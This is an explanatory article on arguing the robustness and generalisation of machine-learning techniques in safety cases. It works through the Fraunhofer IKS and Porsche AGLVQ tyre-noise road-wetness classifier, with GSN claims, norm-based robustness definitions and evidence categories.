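# Arguing the Inherent Robustness and Generalisation of a Machine-Learning Technique in a Safety Case

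## Background: safety cases, learned components and the two properties

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Such components find pedestrians in camera images, read road signs and, in a system from Fraunhofer IKS and Porsche, tell wet roads from dry ones by tyre noise. Where a mistake could injure someone, the developers have to convince an assessor before deployment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

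Most of the evidence in a safety case for a learned component will be test results, but some can come from the technique, meaning the kind of model and the algorithm that trains it. A property is inherent to a technique if every model the technique produces under stated conditions has it, so an engineer can argue for the property without examining a particular model. The two properties considered here are robustness, roughly the ability to withstand small changes of input, and generalisation, roughly the ability to handle new cases. Burton writes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) that "an essential part of the safety argument" is a justification that the chosen approach has the inherent potential to meet its safety requirements.

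### Safety cases

In a safety case, developers set out their reasoning and evidence for the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The use and the environment are part of the claim, so a case for a car on dry motorways does not show that the same car is safe on snow. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards and regulations require a safety case.

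Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community of safety engineers, maintains the definition in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN terms a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence, and an oval marked "A" holds an assumption, a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. Written out as text, a small fragment looks like this:

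> Goal G1: System X is acceptably safe to operate in its defined environment.
> Strategy S1: Argue by elimination of all hazards. (Assumption A1: the engineers have identified all credible hazards.)
> Goal G2: The design eliminates hazard H1. (Solution Sn1: the fault tree for H1.)

A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of faults that could lead to a hazard. A full case would have a goal like G2 for every hazard on the list. If nobody thought of some further hazard, the fault tree is still correct and G2 is still true, but A1 is false and G1 may be too. Assessors therefore spend as much effort on strategies and assumptions as on the evidence. SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true; the drawing only shows a reader where to challenge it. The British defence laboratory Dstl recommends challenging it hard, and its *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous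 Systems* tells developers who find no negative evidence that they probably have not looked hard enough.

### Making a learned component

In supervised learning, the most common form, developers start from a set of inputs paired with correct outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). They assume an unknown function f produced the outputs, and they look for a function h that approximates f, including on inputs outside the set.

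Developers begin by choosing a technique, which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of the learning process*, describe as deciding the type of model and, where applicable, its variant and structure. The safety case should contain a claim about that choice. The argument template from Paterson and colleagues includes the claim that the type of model is appropriate for meeting the safety requirements, and uses the development log as evidence. In their running example, a detector for stop signs, the log records that the team picked the object-detection network YOLO because others had used it successfully in a similar setting. That track record has some value as evidence, but an argument from inherent properties would support the same claim with firmer evidence, derived from the technique itself.

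Next, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. The developers check the trained model on validation data that they kept back, change the training settings (hyperparameters) and train again, often many times.

Good results on the validation data are weak evidence after so many rounds of tuning against them, so developers hold out further data for testing. Dstl compares testing on the training data to giving a student the exam paper together with the answers. Testing on data unrelated to the training data is no better. Paterson and colleagues ask for two held-out sets, one that the development team uses to compare its candidate models and one for verification that is collected and managed independently of the team.

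Deployment changes the component again. Engineers convert the trained model to run on the target hardware, which may store numbers less precisely than the training computers, and the converted model can behave differently from the one that passed the tests.

### Why testing stops short of proof

A tester of conventional software can compare its behaviour with a specification. Burton argues that nobody can write a complete specification for any but the most trivial uses of machine learning. For example, "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect one, how much of the body a parked car may hide, or how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. Developers use training examples in place of the missing detail, but Dstl points out that these express the requirements only partially.

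What engineers can write down is a set of guarantees G that the output must satisfy whenever the input satisfies certain assumptions A. In Burton's notation, with I for the set of all inputs and M for the learned system, safety would mean:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Ideally, the output would meet the guarantees for every input that meets the assumptions. No test programme can check this, because there are too many possible inputs. A single high-definition video frame consists of more than six million numbers. The practical target is that the guarantees hold with at least a stated probability, called the acceptance criterion, over the inputs that occur in operation. Testers estimate the actual probability from the failure rate, which is the number of failed tests divided by the number of tests.

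The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the tests match real use. Suppose a team tests a road classifier on 10,000 recordings, of which 200 come from heavy rain, and finds 25 errors in the heavy rain and 25 in everything else. The measured failure rate is 0.5%, which meets an acceptance criterion of 99% accuracy. But if heavy rain makes up a fifth of actual driving, the failure rate in use is about 2.7% and the classifier misses the criterion. The team could correct for this if it knew how often each condition occurs, but Burton notes that no one can characterise that distribution perfectly for systems as complex as autonomous driving.

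Developers limit the problem by declaring an operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework* makes this domain a key part of the developer's argument because the domain also guides the choice of data.

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), the domain captures the conditions under which the learned part must operate as expected. Even a few conditions can produce many combinations. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list six features, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each. These give 1,728 combinations, without counting changes in the background or the speed of the car. They accept that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems and look for other evidence to add to the tests. An inherent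 property is attractive because it also covers untested inputs.

### Robustness and the size of a change

Robustness means that the output stays correct, or changes little, when an input changes slightly in a stated way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes the "changes little" version as a formula in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, under the name stability of the model:

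‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

A model is robust if, whenever two inputs x and x′ differ by less than δ, its outputs differ by less than ε. This definition does not require the outputs to be correct, so a model that gives the same wrong output for nearby inputs satisfies it.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a change in many numbers into a single size. If a change adds 3 to one input value, 4 to another and nothing to a third, its L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5. Its L∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. Engineers also use L0, the number of values that changed, which is 2 here, though it is not strictly a norm. The choice of norm matters a great deal for large inputs. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a change of 0.3 to every pixel has an L∞ size of 0.3 but an L2 size of 8.4.

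An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) defines it more strictly, as the smallest change that brings a correctly classified input to the point where another class scores at least as high as the right one. The size of that change is the distance from the input to the model's decision boundary. This distance matters even without an attacker, because sensor noise could in principle push an input across the same boundary.

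### Generalisation and its failures

Generalisation is performance on inputs that the developers did not use in training. The classic cause of poor generalisation is overfitting, in which the model fits accidental features of the training examples instead of the pattern behind them. An extreme case is a program that stores every training recording with its label and guesses the label of any other recording. Its training error is zero, but with two classes it gets about half of new recordings wrong.

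Held-out tests can expose overfitting if the held-out data resemble the inputs the system will receive in operation. Under distribution shift they do not, because the operational inputs differ from the data the developers used. For example, a classifier trained on summer tyres may be given winter tyres. EASA expects data from a different time or environment to differ in this way, and its definition of generalisation covers only new data from the same distribution as the training data.

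An assessor should check how each document defines "robustness" and "generalisation", because their scope varies. Ashmore and colleagues count good performance on flooded roads and after sensor failures as robustness, although neither is a slight change. EASA defines robustness as maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions, and treats generalisation as part of it.

### Why neither property implies the other

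A road classifier that always outputs "dry" is perfectly stable, because no change to the sound can alter its output, but it is wrong on every wet road.

Saralajew and colleagues found the opposite case. They trained or downloaded several classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, and ran nine kinds of attack on 10,000 test images. The table gives the share of images that four of the models still classified correctly under the worst attack for each image. GLVQ measures the distance between an image and learned typical examples, or prototypes, of each digit. GMLVQ also learns a transformation that it applies before measuring the distance.

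| Model | Unaltered images | L2 change up to 1.5 | L∞ change up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 99% | 50% | 0% | 73% |
| Neural network trained on attacked images | 99% | 52% | 93% | 1% |
| GLVQ, 1 prototype per digit | 83% | 49% | 2% | 64% |
| GMLVQ, 49 prototypes per digit | 93% | 3% | 0% | 18% |

The two neural networks are equally accurate on new, unaltered images, but under L∞ changes one still classifies 93% correctly and the other none. GMLVQ is ten points more accurate than GLVQ on unaltered images, but its accuracy collapses under L2 changes, while GLVQ still classifies about half the images correctly. The specially trained network does very well against the kind of change it trained on but fails almost completely when an attacker may alter a dozen pixels freely, so a claim of robustness is almost meaningless unless it names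 a norm. All the accuracy figures under attack are upper limits, since a stronger attack might find errors that these nine missed.

A well-known theorem seems to contradict all this, but it concerns the robustness of the learning algorithm. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) proved that robust learning algorithms generalise, and that a weaker form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. Here, an algorithm is robust if one can divide the labelled inputs into a finite number of regions such that a training example and a new example in the same region always have nearly the same loss. Generalisation means that the error on new data is close to the error on the training data.

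An algorithm that always returns the "dry" classifier passes this test with two regions, dry roads and wet roads. Its error on new data will be close to its training error. If 30% of the roads are wet, both are about 30%. The theorem is sound, but an assessor who reads "generalises" in this sense still has to ask how large the training error was. Conversely, *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model that generalises well may not come from a robust algorithm.

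The relation between robustness and generalisation depends on how the input is changed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) separates changes that lead to another realistic input, such as a digit in slightly different handwriting, from changes that lead to an image no pen would produce. Robustness to the realistic changes was clearly related to generalisation, which makes sense because the altered input is in effect a new case. The experiments found no such link for arbitrary changes, but they found no necessary conflict either, since giving a fixed kind of model more training data improved its generalisation without reducing its robustness.

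### What a claim can be about

A claim of robustness or generalisation can concern the family of functions, the training algorithm, the trained model or the whole signal chain. Engineers can judge the family and the algorithm before training, but they can judge the trained model and the whole chain only afterwards.

The family is the set of all functions that the chosen kind of model could become. For example, a model might multiply each of ten inputs by a weight and add the results to give a score, with the design keeping every weight between −1 and 1. If no input changes by more than 0.01, the score cannot change by more than 0.1, whichever weights training produces. An engineer knows this before any data is collected, but it does not show whether the score will be any good.

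The training algorithm uses data to pick one function from the family, so claims about the algorithm concern its behaviour across many possible datasets. EASA asks applicants to analyse whether the resulting model changes a lot when data points are replaced or mislabelled. The robustness in Xu's theorem is also a property of the training algorithm. Such claims usually need an assumption about where the data come from, typically that training examples and later inputs are independent draws from one source. This assumption has to be stated and defended in the safety case.

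A trained model is one particular function, and its test accuracy and the distance from a given image to its nearest adversarial example apply only to that model. Paterson and colleagues note that training involves chance, so each run produces a different model. Evidence about one model therefore doesn't automatically apply to the model that replaces it after retraining.

The signal chain runs from the sensor through any filtering to the model, then through later processing to the system's action. A filter that amplifies its input twentyfold turns a disturbance of 0.01 into one of 0.2, which can shift the score of the ten-input model above by 2 instead of 0.1. But later processing can tolerate a few scattered misses because a camera records many frames of the same stop sign, though Burton warns that errors in consecutive frames are harder to catch.

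## A worked case: the tyre-noise classifier

The tyre-noise classifier is near the start of such a chain. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety case for it that the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the carmaker Porsche developed together. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, and the classifier uses it to determine in real time whether the road is dry. The car's chassis and powertrain controls use the result, along with other information, to adapt to the available grip, for instance by adjusting the suspension or the spoiler.

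The two classes are "dry" and "not dry". A road counts as dry only if nothing is between it and the tyre, so water, snow and fallen leaves make it "not dry". The team used machine learning because it could handle a wide range of signal patterns within strict time limits.

### Why only a false "dry" is dangerous

The car may rely on grip that is not there if the classifier outputs "dry" on a wet road, whereas an output of "not dry" on a dry road makes the car more cautious than it needs to be. Burton and colleagues therefore treat only the false "dry" as a safety problem, and the safety requirement is that the classifier must not output "dry" when the road is not dry.

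This requirement is rated ASIL B. Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) come from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and determine how strictly developers have to work. Engineers derive the level from how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure matters, and how well the driver could control it. The levels run from A, the least demanding, to D. QM (quality management) is below A and carries no safety requirements.

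An earlier version of the classifier had only QM requirements. The chassis control limited how far the classifier's output could change the car's behaviour, so a mistake could do little harm. The limits also restricted the benefit, and when the team considered relaxing them, more responsibility for safety fell on the classifier. The rating therefore depends on how the rest of the car uses the output, and an assessor should recheck the rating whenever that use changes.

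For ASIL B, developers have to follow the standard's guidelines on hardware faults and programming errors. These are little help when a classifier runs exactly as programmed but classifies a wet road as dry. The team addressed that problem with methods adapted from ISO/PAS 21448, a specification for hazards that arise without any fault.

The task is easier than many others because a safe output is always available. The system combines samples from several sensors over several time steps before it reports "dry", and it reports "not dry" when predictions conflict. For ambiguous sounds it can report an invalid result, which also leads to cautious control. Many learned components have no such fallback. An emergency braking system that treated every doubtful shape as a pedestrian would cause rear-end collisions.

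### How the algorithm works

The algorithm is adaptive generalised learning vector quantisation (AGLVQ). It extends GLVQ, the prototype method from the digit-classifier comparison above, by letting prototypes change with the circumstances. Graeber, Vetter and colleagues set out the mathematics in *AGLVQ* in the same year, and two Porsche engineers worked on both papers.

The first step turns a stretch of sound into a list of numbers called features. Burton and colleagues do not specify which features they use, but for a related task Graeber and colleagues computed the sound energy in 64 frequency bands. For a simpler example with two bands and invented numbers, suppose a recording made on a dry road at 100 km/h has the features (41, 23), meaning 41 decibels in the low band and 23 in the high band.

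Training produces a prototype for each class, in the same form as a recording. Say the dry prototype is (40, 20) and the not-dry prototype is (42, 32), with more energy in the high band because wet roads hiss. To improve the prototypes, the algorithm computes two distances for each training recording x: d⁺, to the nearest prototype of the right class, and d⁻, to the nearest prototype of a wrong class. It combines them into

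μ(x) = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

which lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if the recording is closer to the right prototype. The loss is the sum of f(μ(x)) over all training recordings, where f is an increasing function. With squared distances, the recording above has d⁺ = 1² + 3² = 10 and d⁻ = 1² + 9² = 82, so μ = −72/92, or about −0.78. Moving the dry prototype halfway towards the recording lowers d⁺ to 2.5 and μ to about −0.94. Training consists of many small moves of this sort, which pull the right prototype towards each recording and push the wrong one away.

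The pushing can improve the classification by moving a prototype to where no real recording would lie, and an engineer learns little from inspecting such a prototype. Graeber and colleagues therefore add a second loss, the mean squared difference between the prototype and the recordings. They first train with this loss alone, so that the prototypes become representative, and then introduce the loss that separates the classes. The engineers have to choose the balance between the two losses.

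Tyres are louder at higher speed, so a prototype that suits 100 km/h fits badly at 150. AGLVQ deals with this by adding a polynomial to the static prototype wₛ:

w(c) = wₛ + a·c + b·c² + …

Here c describes the context, such as the speed, and a, b and so on are learned coefficients, each with one value per feature. If c is the speed in units of 100 km/h, the dry prototype might be (30, 10) + (12, 12)·c − (2, 2)·c². That gives (40, 20) at 100 km/h and (43.5, 23.5) at 150 km/h.

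In the last step, plain GLVQ would output the class of the nearest prototype, but the road classifier outputs "dry" only if ‖x − w(c)‖ ≤ θ, where w(c) is the dry prototype, and "not dry" otherwise. With θ = 6, the recording at (41, 23) is 3.2 from the dry prototype and counts as dry. The threshold matters most for unfamiliar sounds. A recording at (60, 20) is 20 from the dry prototype and 21.6 from the other, so the nearest-prototype rule would output "dry" although the sound resembles neither class. The threshold rule outputs "not dry".

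### The argument from the choice of technique

The safety case makes separate claims about the team's understanding of the operating domain, the technique, the training data and the trained model. In paraphrase, the claims that concern the technique or make up for its limits are:

> G3: The training data cover the critical conditions.
> G4.1: The strengths of AGLVQ support its use for this task.
> G4.2: The engineers know the weaknesses of AGLVQ, and the countermeasures are effective.
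> G5: The trained classifier performs well enough.

Much of the support for G4.1 comes from how easy the classifier is to inspect. A prototype has the same form as a processed recording, so specialists could check that it had the known properties of dry-road noise. The matching rule and the polynomial are simple enough that the engineers could also analyse the boundary of the "dry" region and find potential patterns of error. This is good evidence that the model has learned something about roads rather than an accident of the training data. However, the prototype only marks the centre of the region, so the engineers need the test data to check whether some wet roads produce sounds inside the threshold.

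Burton and colleagues also claim that the classifier is robust. They report that in no part of the feature space could small changes to individual features cause drastic and unexpected changes in the output, and they contrast this with neural networks. The claim is plausible, because a change of size 0.1 in the features changes the distance to a fixed prototype by at most 0.1 (the section on simple models gives the proof). A change that small can still flip the class, since a recording at distance 5.95 is "dry" and one at 6.05 is not, but only if the recording was already close to the threshold.

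This claim starts at the features, after the conversion from sound. The context affects the result separately, through the polynomial. The team examined individual parts of the chain. For example, they analysed mathematically what the audio compression loses, and they used a simulation environment in which they could add noise to the signal.

Under G4.2, the paper acknowledges that AGLVQ generalises poorly. One prototype with one threshold has to represent every dry road. If smooth asphalt and coarse concrete sound different, the engineers must choose between a wide threshold, which accepts some wet roads as dry, and a narrow one, which excludes some dry roads. Moving the prototype with the context helped to some extent, but not enough for completely new types of road surface. An unfamiliar dry surface will probably fall outside the threshold and only reduce performance somewhat. The dangerous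 case is an unfamiliar wet surface that sounds like a dry one, because the threshold will not exclude it.

The polynomial improved generalisation but also introduced a new risk. In certain situations it moved the dry prototype slightly towards the region of non-dry roads, which could make the one dangerous error, classifying a non-dry road as dry, more likely. Suppose a damp road at 150 km/h gives the features (44, 29.5). The distance to the correct dry prototype, (43.5, 23.5), is 6.02, so the output is "not dry". If the polynomial overshoots by 1.5 decibels in the high band, the distance falls to 4.5 and the car treats the damp road as dry.

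AGLVQ also lacks a proper measure of uncertainty, because it provides only the Euclidean distance, which does not fully account for the relation between the features. If the two bands usually get louder together, a recording that is 3 decibels above the prototype in both is normal, while one that is 3 above in one band and 3 below in the other is unusual, yet both are at a distance of 4.2.

The team derived additional technical requirements from these limitations. It also proposed two checks for use while driving: an estimate of the uncertainty of each result, and detection of sounds unlike the training data. Both methods were still to be developed, and the paper reports no results for them. That part of G4.2 remains open until someone shows that the checks catch the wet roads that the classifier misses. The countermeasures in the design itself, such as the preference for "not dry" and the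 combination of several sensors, are better supported. The engineers could also skew the audio signals towards the not-dry prototype if required.

Burton and colleagues conclude that AGLVQ is generally suitable for the task, but that its limitations mean the training data and validation results must also provide evidence. G4 therefore cannot support the safety case without G3 and G5.

### What the analysis saved and what it left untested

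To plan the tests, the team listed what can affect the sound. The main influences were the tyres, the road surface and the medium that carries the sound. The team broke each down into properties, such as rubber mixture, pressure and dimensions for the tyres. Even for this fairly simple component there were far too many combinations to test, so the team used expert judgement to reduce them. For tyre dimensions, they tested only the smallest and the largest. They also left out combinations of properties where they could find no effect beyond that of each property alone.

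The robustness of the technique supported a further reduction in testing. Because the distance changes gradually with the features, the engineers could more easily investigate the influence of a factor such as tread depth, and could consider fewer factors when checking test coverage. The paper reports "a significant reduction in the amount of in-field tests" but doesn't give the number of tests or kilometres. The potential reduction is large, since leaving out one factor with four levels cuts the number of combinations to a quarter.

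The geometry of the classifier justifies some of these savings better than others. The "dry" region is a ball around the prototype, and a straight line between two points in a ball stays inside it. So if the features move along a straight line as a tyre wears, and both new and worn tyres give "dry" on a dry road, every tyre in between does too. The same argument fails for points outside the ball. Suppose new tyres on a wet road give the features (33, 24) and worn ones give (47, 24). Both are 8.1 from the dry prototype at (40, 20), well beyond the threshold of 6. But a half-worn tyre at (40, 24) is only 4 away, so the classifier outputs "dry". Testing only new and worn tyres would therefore rule out the harmless error of calling a dry road wet, but miss the dangerous error of calling a wet road dry. The engineers would need intermediate tests, close enough together that the features cannot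 cross the threshold between them. To choose that spacing, they have to know how quickly the features change with tread depth.

Burton and colleagues suggest that the absence of amplified changes may make the classifier much less susceptible to adversarial attacks, but they did not explicitly investigate this. The closest evidence is an experiment with handwritten digits by Saralajew and colleagues. Giving plain GLVQ 128 prototypes per digit instead of one raised its accuracy from 83% to 95% on unaltered images and from 49% to 68% under L2 changes, but only to 5% under L∞ changes. The road classifier has a single prototype for "dry", which was the weaker arrangement in the digit experiment for both unaltered and altered images. However, digits are a poor guide to tyre noise, and an attacker would have to alter the sound in a wheel housing or tamper with the signal.

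For G5, the team measured accuracy, precision and recall for each class. Recall for "not dry", the share of non-dry roads that the classifier catches, matters most for safety. A smaller threshold raises this recall but also makes the classifier reject more dry roads. The team used the measurements to find suitable thresholds and set acceptance criteria, such as a certain accuracy for each class on all validation datasets. The authors publish neither the criteria nor the results. They also leave open what statistical performance the classifier must demonstrate, how detailed the list of conditions must be and when testing can stop. They recommend that a qualified third party evaluate the case.

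### Results on tread depth

Graeber and colleagues publish accuracy figures for AGLVQ, but for a different task, classifying a tyre as new, half-worn or worn from its sound. They recorded the sound with a microphone in the wheel arch and used the vehicle's speed as the context. They also tested the algorithm on artificial signals with three basic shapes (a cosine, a straight line and a triangle), which changed linearly or non-linearly with an artificial context variable. The table gives the accuracy of GMLVQ, the variant with a learned transformation, when its prototypes are fixed and when a polynomial or a neural network moves them.

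| What moves the prototypes | Artificial signals, linear change | Artificial signals, non-linear change | Tread depth, training data | Tread depth, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed) | 95.11% | 80.22% | 86.69% | 72.78% |
| Polynomial | 100% | 80.56% | 95.06% | 80.83% |
| Neural network | 100% | 100% | 95.97% | 80.40% |

The polynomial raised test accuracy on tread depth by eight points, a substantial gain, but it did not narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, which was about 14 points with or without it. The model still misclassified almost one test recording in five. The neural network did no better on the test data, which favours the polynomial because engineers can read it.

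On the artificial signals, the polynomial handled linear changes perfectly but hardly helped with non-linear ones, so the technique adapts to the context only if the engineers choose a suitable form for the dependence on it. Graeber and colleagues also use a separate polynomial for each context factor, so the model cannot represent an effect of speed that depends on, say, tyre pressure.

We can infer little from these figures about how often the road classifier is wrong. The task is different, and the road classifier uses the ordinary Euclidean distance, while the table is for GMLVQ, the variant that did worst under attack in the digit experiments. The adaptive version of plain GLVQ, which is closer to the road classifier, did not show a similar gain on tread depth. A version that learns a weight for each feature did not either, and it ended up using only one of the 64 features.

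### Later work

Porsche already sells a related system. Acoustic sensors in the front wheel housings of the 911 detect stirred-up water, according to *Water Music*, an article in Porsche's customer magazine *Christophorus*. The car then makes its stability and traction controls more sensitive and advises the driver to switch on Wet Mode. *Indirekte Schätzung des Fahrbahnnässegrads zur Detektion von gefährlichen Fahrzuständen* (2023) presents the fundamentals of a system for the same generation of the 911 that estimates wetness from the vibrations spray causes in the bodywork. Burton and colleagues use the noise of the tyre on the road, so evidence about a spray detector would not directly support their case.

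Staiger (2024), in *Ein Beitrag zur Erfassung des Fahrbahnzustands und dessen Validierung*, a doctoral thesis with tests on Porsche cars, used a wetness sensor in the wheel housing as one input to an estimate of grip. The estimates were too high, which is the dangerous direction, so Staiger widened the sensor's "wet" and "very wet" classes to correct them. The thesis also compares two sets of rules for combining the inputs, one based on expert knowledge and one learned from measured data. The learned rules were less accurate and contained a reversed relationship with speed whose origin Staiger could not find. Staiger concluded that such models were not yet usable for safety functions, because nobody could follow their decisions from beginning to end. AGLVQ meets at least part of that objection because its prototypes and polynomial are readable.

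Fraunhofer IKS has since turned its approach into a general service. Its undated web page *Safe AI Sensors*, which appears to be about the same project, describes the same three steps of domain analysis, system design, and verification and validation. The institute now divides the operating domain by the factors that affect performance so that engineers can verify the component statistically, which addresses one of the questions the 2021 case left open. It also promises fewer test kilometres, again without figures. The institute's *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions* aligns its safety arguments with the two documents the original team used and with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that did not exist in 2021.

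## Stating the claim and finding what the standards require

The tyre-noise team claimed that small changes to the features never cause drastic, unexpected changes in the output. An assessor cannot check this as worded because "small" and "drastic" are undefined. A checkable claim states the level it concerns (the family of functions, the training algorithm, the trained model or the signal chain), the input changes and how to measure them, the operating domain, the dangerous error, and a numerical target.

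### From a requirement to a number

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building safety cases for learned components, and shows how to get from a general requirement to a number. In its example, a car must locate pedestrians correctly when it is 50 metres from a crossing. For the learned component, this becomes the requirement that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The developers then add performance requirements, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and robustness requirements, such as doing so in all the lighting conditions of the operating domain.

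AMLAS makes both kinds of requirement mandatory and ties them to the outputs that matter for safety. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph, but a plain accuracy figure counts the two errors equally. *MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, comes from a research project for EASA and sets a target for software that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions: a word error rate of 10% regardless of noise, accent and speaking speed. This target has the same problem, because a wrong digit in an altitude counts the same as a wrong word in a greeting.

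The stop-sign detector from Paterson and colleagues also has a numerical target for robustness. Its mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, must be at least 0.90 over the listed ranges of conditions such as rain, fog and glare. An assessor should ask whether "over" means on average or in every combination. If a tenth of the test images show heavy fog, a detector that scores 0.5 on those and 0.95 on the rest still averages just over 0.90. A low number of false detections can also offset missed signs in the combined score. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the developers to show that meeting the threshold satisfies the separate safety requirements behind it, though giving each kind of error its own limit would be simpler.

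Some input changes have no natural size. Galibert and colleagues distinguish changes to an image at the level of pixels, domain, objects, scene and scenario. A norm suits pixel changes, but it can't usefully describe a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. For such changes, the claim has to list the conditions in words, and the evidence will mostly be tests.

### The tyre-noise claim, rewritten

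Suppose the operating domain D covers speeds from 30 to 200 km/h, an approved list of tyres, and the types of road surface in the training data. For the worked case's two-band example, where the "dry" threshold is 6 decibels, the claim could be split into five parts. The numbers are invented.

> C1 (family of functions): If the features of a recording change by δ decibels in the L2 norm, its distance to any fixed prototype changes by at most δ.
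> C2 (signal chain): Within D, microphone noise, audio compression and errors in the measured speed together change the distance to the dry prototype by at most 2 decibels.
> C3 (trained model): In each weather condition within D, at least 99% of recordings from non-dry roads are more than 2 decibels outside the "dry" threshold.
> C4 (trained model): Within D, the classifier outputs "dry" for at most 0.1% of new recordings from non-dry roads.
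> C5 (trained model): The limit in C4 also holds on types of road surface that were not in the training data.

Only C1 is an inherent property. It holds for every model of this kind, whatever the training data, and the next section proves it. C1 alone contributes little to safety, because a classifier whose threshold encloses every wet road also satisfies it.

C2 is needed because C1 starts at the features and assumes a fixed prototype, but the AGLVQ prototype moves with the measured speed. With the polynomial from the worked case, a speed error of 5 km/h moves the dry prototype by about 0.6 decibels at 100 km/h and about 0.8 at 30 km/h. The slowest speed in the domain is therefore the worst case, leaving 1.2 of the 2 decibels for noise and compression. Anyone who later extends the domain to lower speeds has to recalculate this margin.

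C3 connects the robustness to the dangerous error, a false "dry". The damp road in the worked case was 6.02 decibels from the dry prototype. The classifier labelled it correctly, but this recording still counts against C3 because a tiny disturbance could change the output to "dry". The wet road, at 8.1 decibels, passes. If C1, C2 and C3 are all true, no disturbance of the expected size can produce a false "dry" for at least 99% of non-dry recordings.

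C4 and C5 are both claims about generalisation, but the evidence for them differs greatly. Tests can support C4 if the test recordings resemble normal driving. The Fraunhofer and Porsche team conceded that AGLVQ copes poorly with completely new surfaces, so the team could not have supported C5. It could drop C5 and keep unfamiliar surfaces outside D, but then the car needs a way to detect when it has left D. Burton argues that a safety case needs separate arguments that its assumptions are valid and remain true in operation.

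### Burton's formulation

Burton's ideal condition, given in the background section, is that the output meets the guarantees G for every input that meets the assumptions A. Engineers can occasionally check this exhaustively. One of the systems that Galibert and colleagues studied is a collision-avoidance function for drones, in which the learned model has to reproduce a set of lookup tables. The tables are finite, so in principle engineers can compare the model with every entry. For sound or images this is hopeless, and Burton replaces the condition with a probabilistic one, based on the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448:

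P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

Here i is an input drawn at random from actual operation, M is the learned system and AC is the acceptance criterion. The left side is the probability that i meets both the assumptions and the guarantees, divided by the probability that i meets the assumptions.

The choice of A can make this condition strict or almost worthless. The guarantee for the tyre-noise classifier is that it does not output "dry" on a road that is not dry, so it cannot break the guarantee on a dry road. If A includes all roads and 5% of driving is on non-dry ones, a classifier that always outputs "dry" meets the guarantee 95% of the time. C4 is worded so that A includes only non-dry roads, where the same classifier never meets the guarantee.

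A classifier that always outputs "not dry" would score 100% but be useless, so Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to maintain acceptable overall performance as well as meet the safety requirements. Burton treats the whole task as an optimisation with conflicting goals, and expects that for many applications a convincing argument will require narrowing the operating domain or accepting that the function will be available less often.

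In Burton's causal model, a limitation of the training data or the model's design leaves the trained model with a weakness, called an insufficiency. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose the weakness and produce a wrong output, which becomes a safety failure if later processing does not catch it. In the tyre-noise case, the design limitation is that one prototype and one threshold have to represent all dry roads. The weakness is a "dry" region that is too wide, the trigger might be a damp road at 150 km/h, and the failure is a car that relies on grip it doesn't have.

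Burton sorts the evidence into four categories according to the part of this chain that it addresses.

| Category | What the engineers do | In the tyre-noise case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct measurement | Estimate the failure rate of the whole learned system from representative tests | Count false "dry" results on new recordings (C4) |
| 2. Evaluation of weaknesses | Measure specific properties of the trained model, such as its robustness or the distribution of its errors | Measure how far non-dry recordings are from the threshold (C3) |
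| 3. Operation-time measures | Detect or compensate for errors while the system runs | Combine several sensors and report "not dry" when they conflict |
| 4. Design-time measures | Change the operating domain, technique, training data or model settings to prevent weaknesses | Choose AGLVQ because of C1 |

Category 3 has its own metric, diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous errors that the measure catches. If the classifier wrongly outputs "dry" for 1% of non-dry recordings and the checks catch 90% of these errors, undetected errors remain in 0.1% of non-dry recordings. The team has to measure coverage for each type of error, because a check that removes isolated mistakes may not catch those caused by a prototype that is in the wrong place for minutes at a time.

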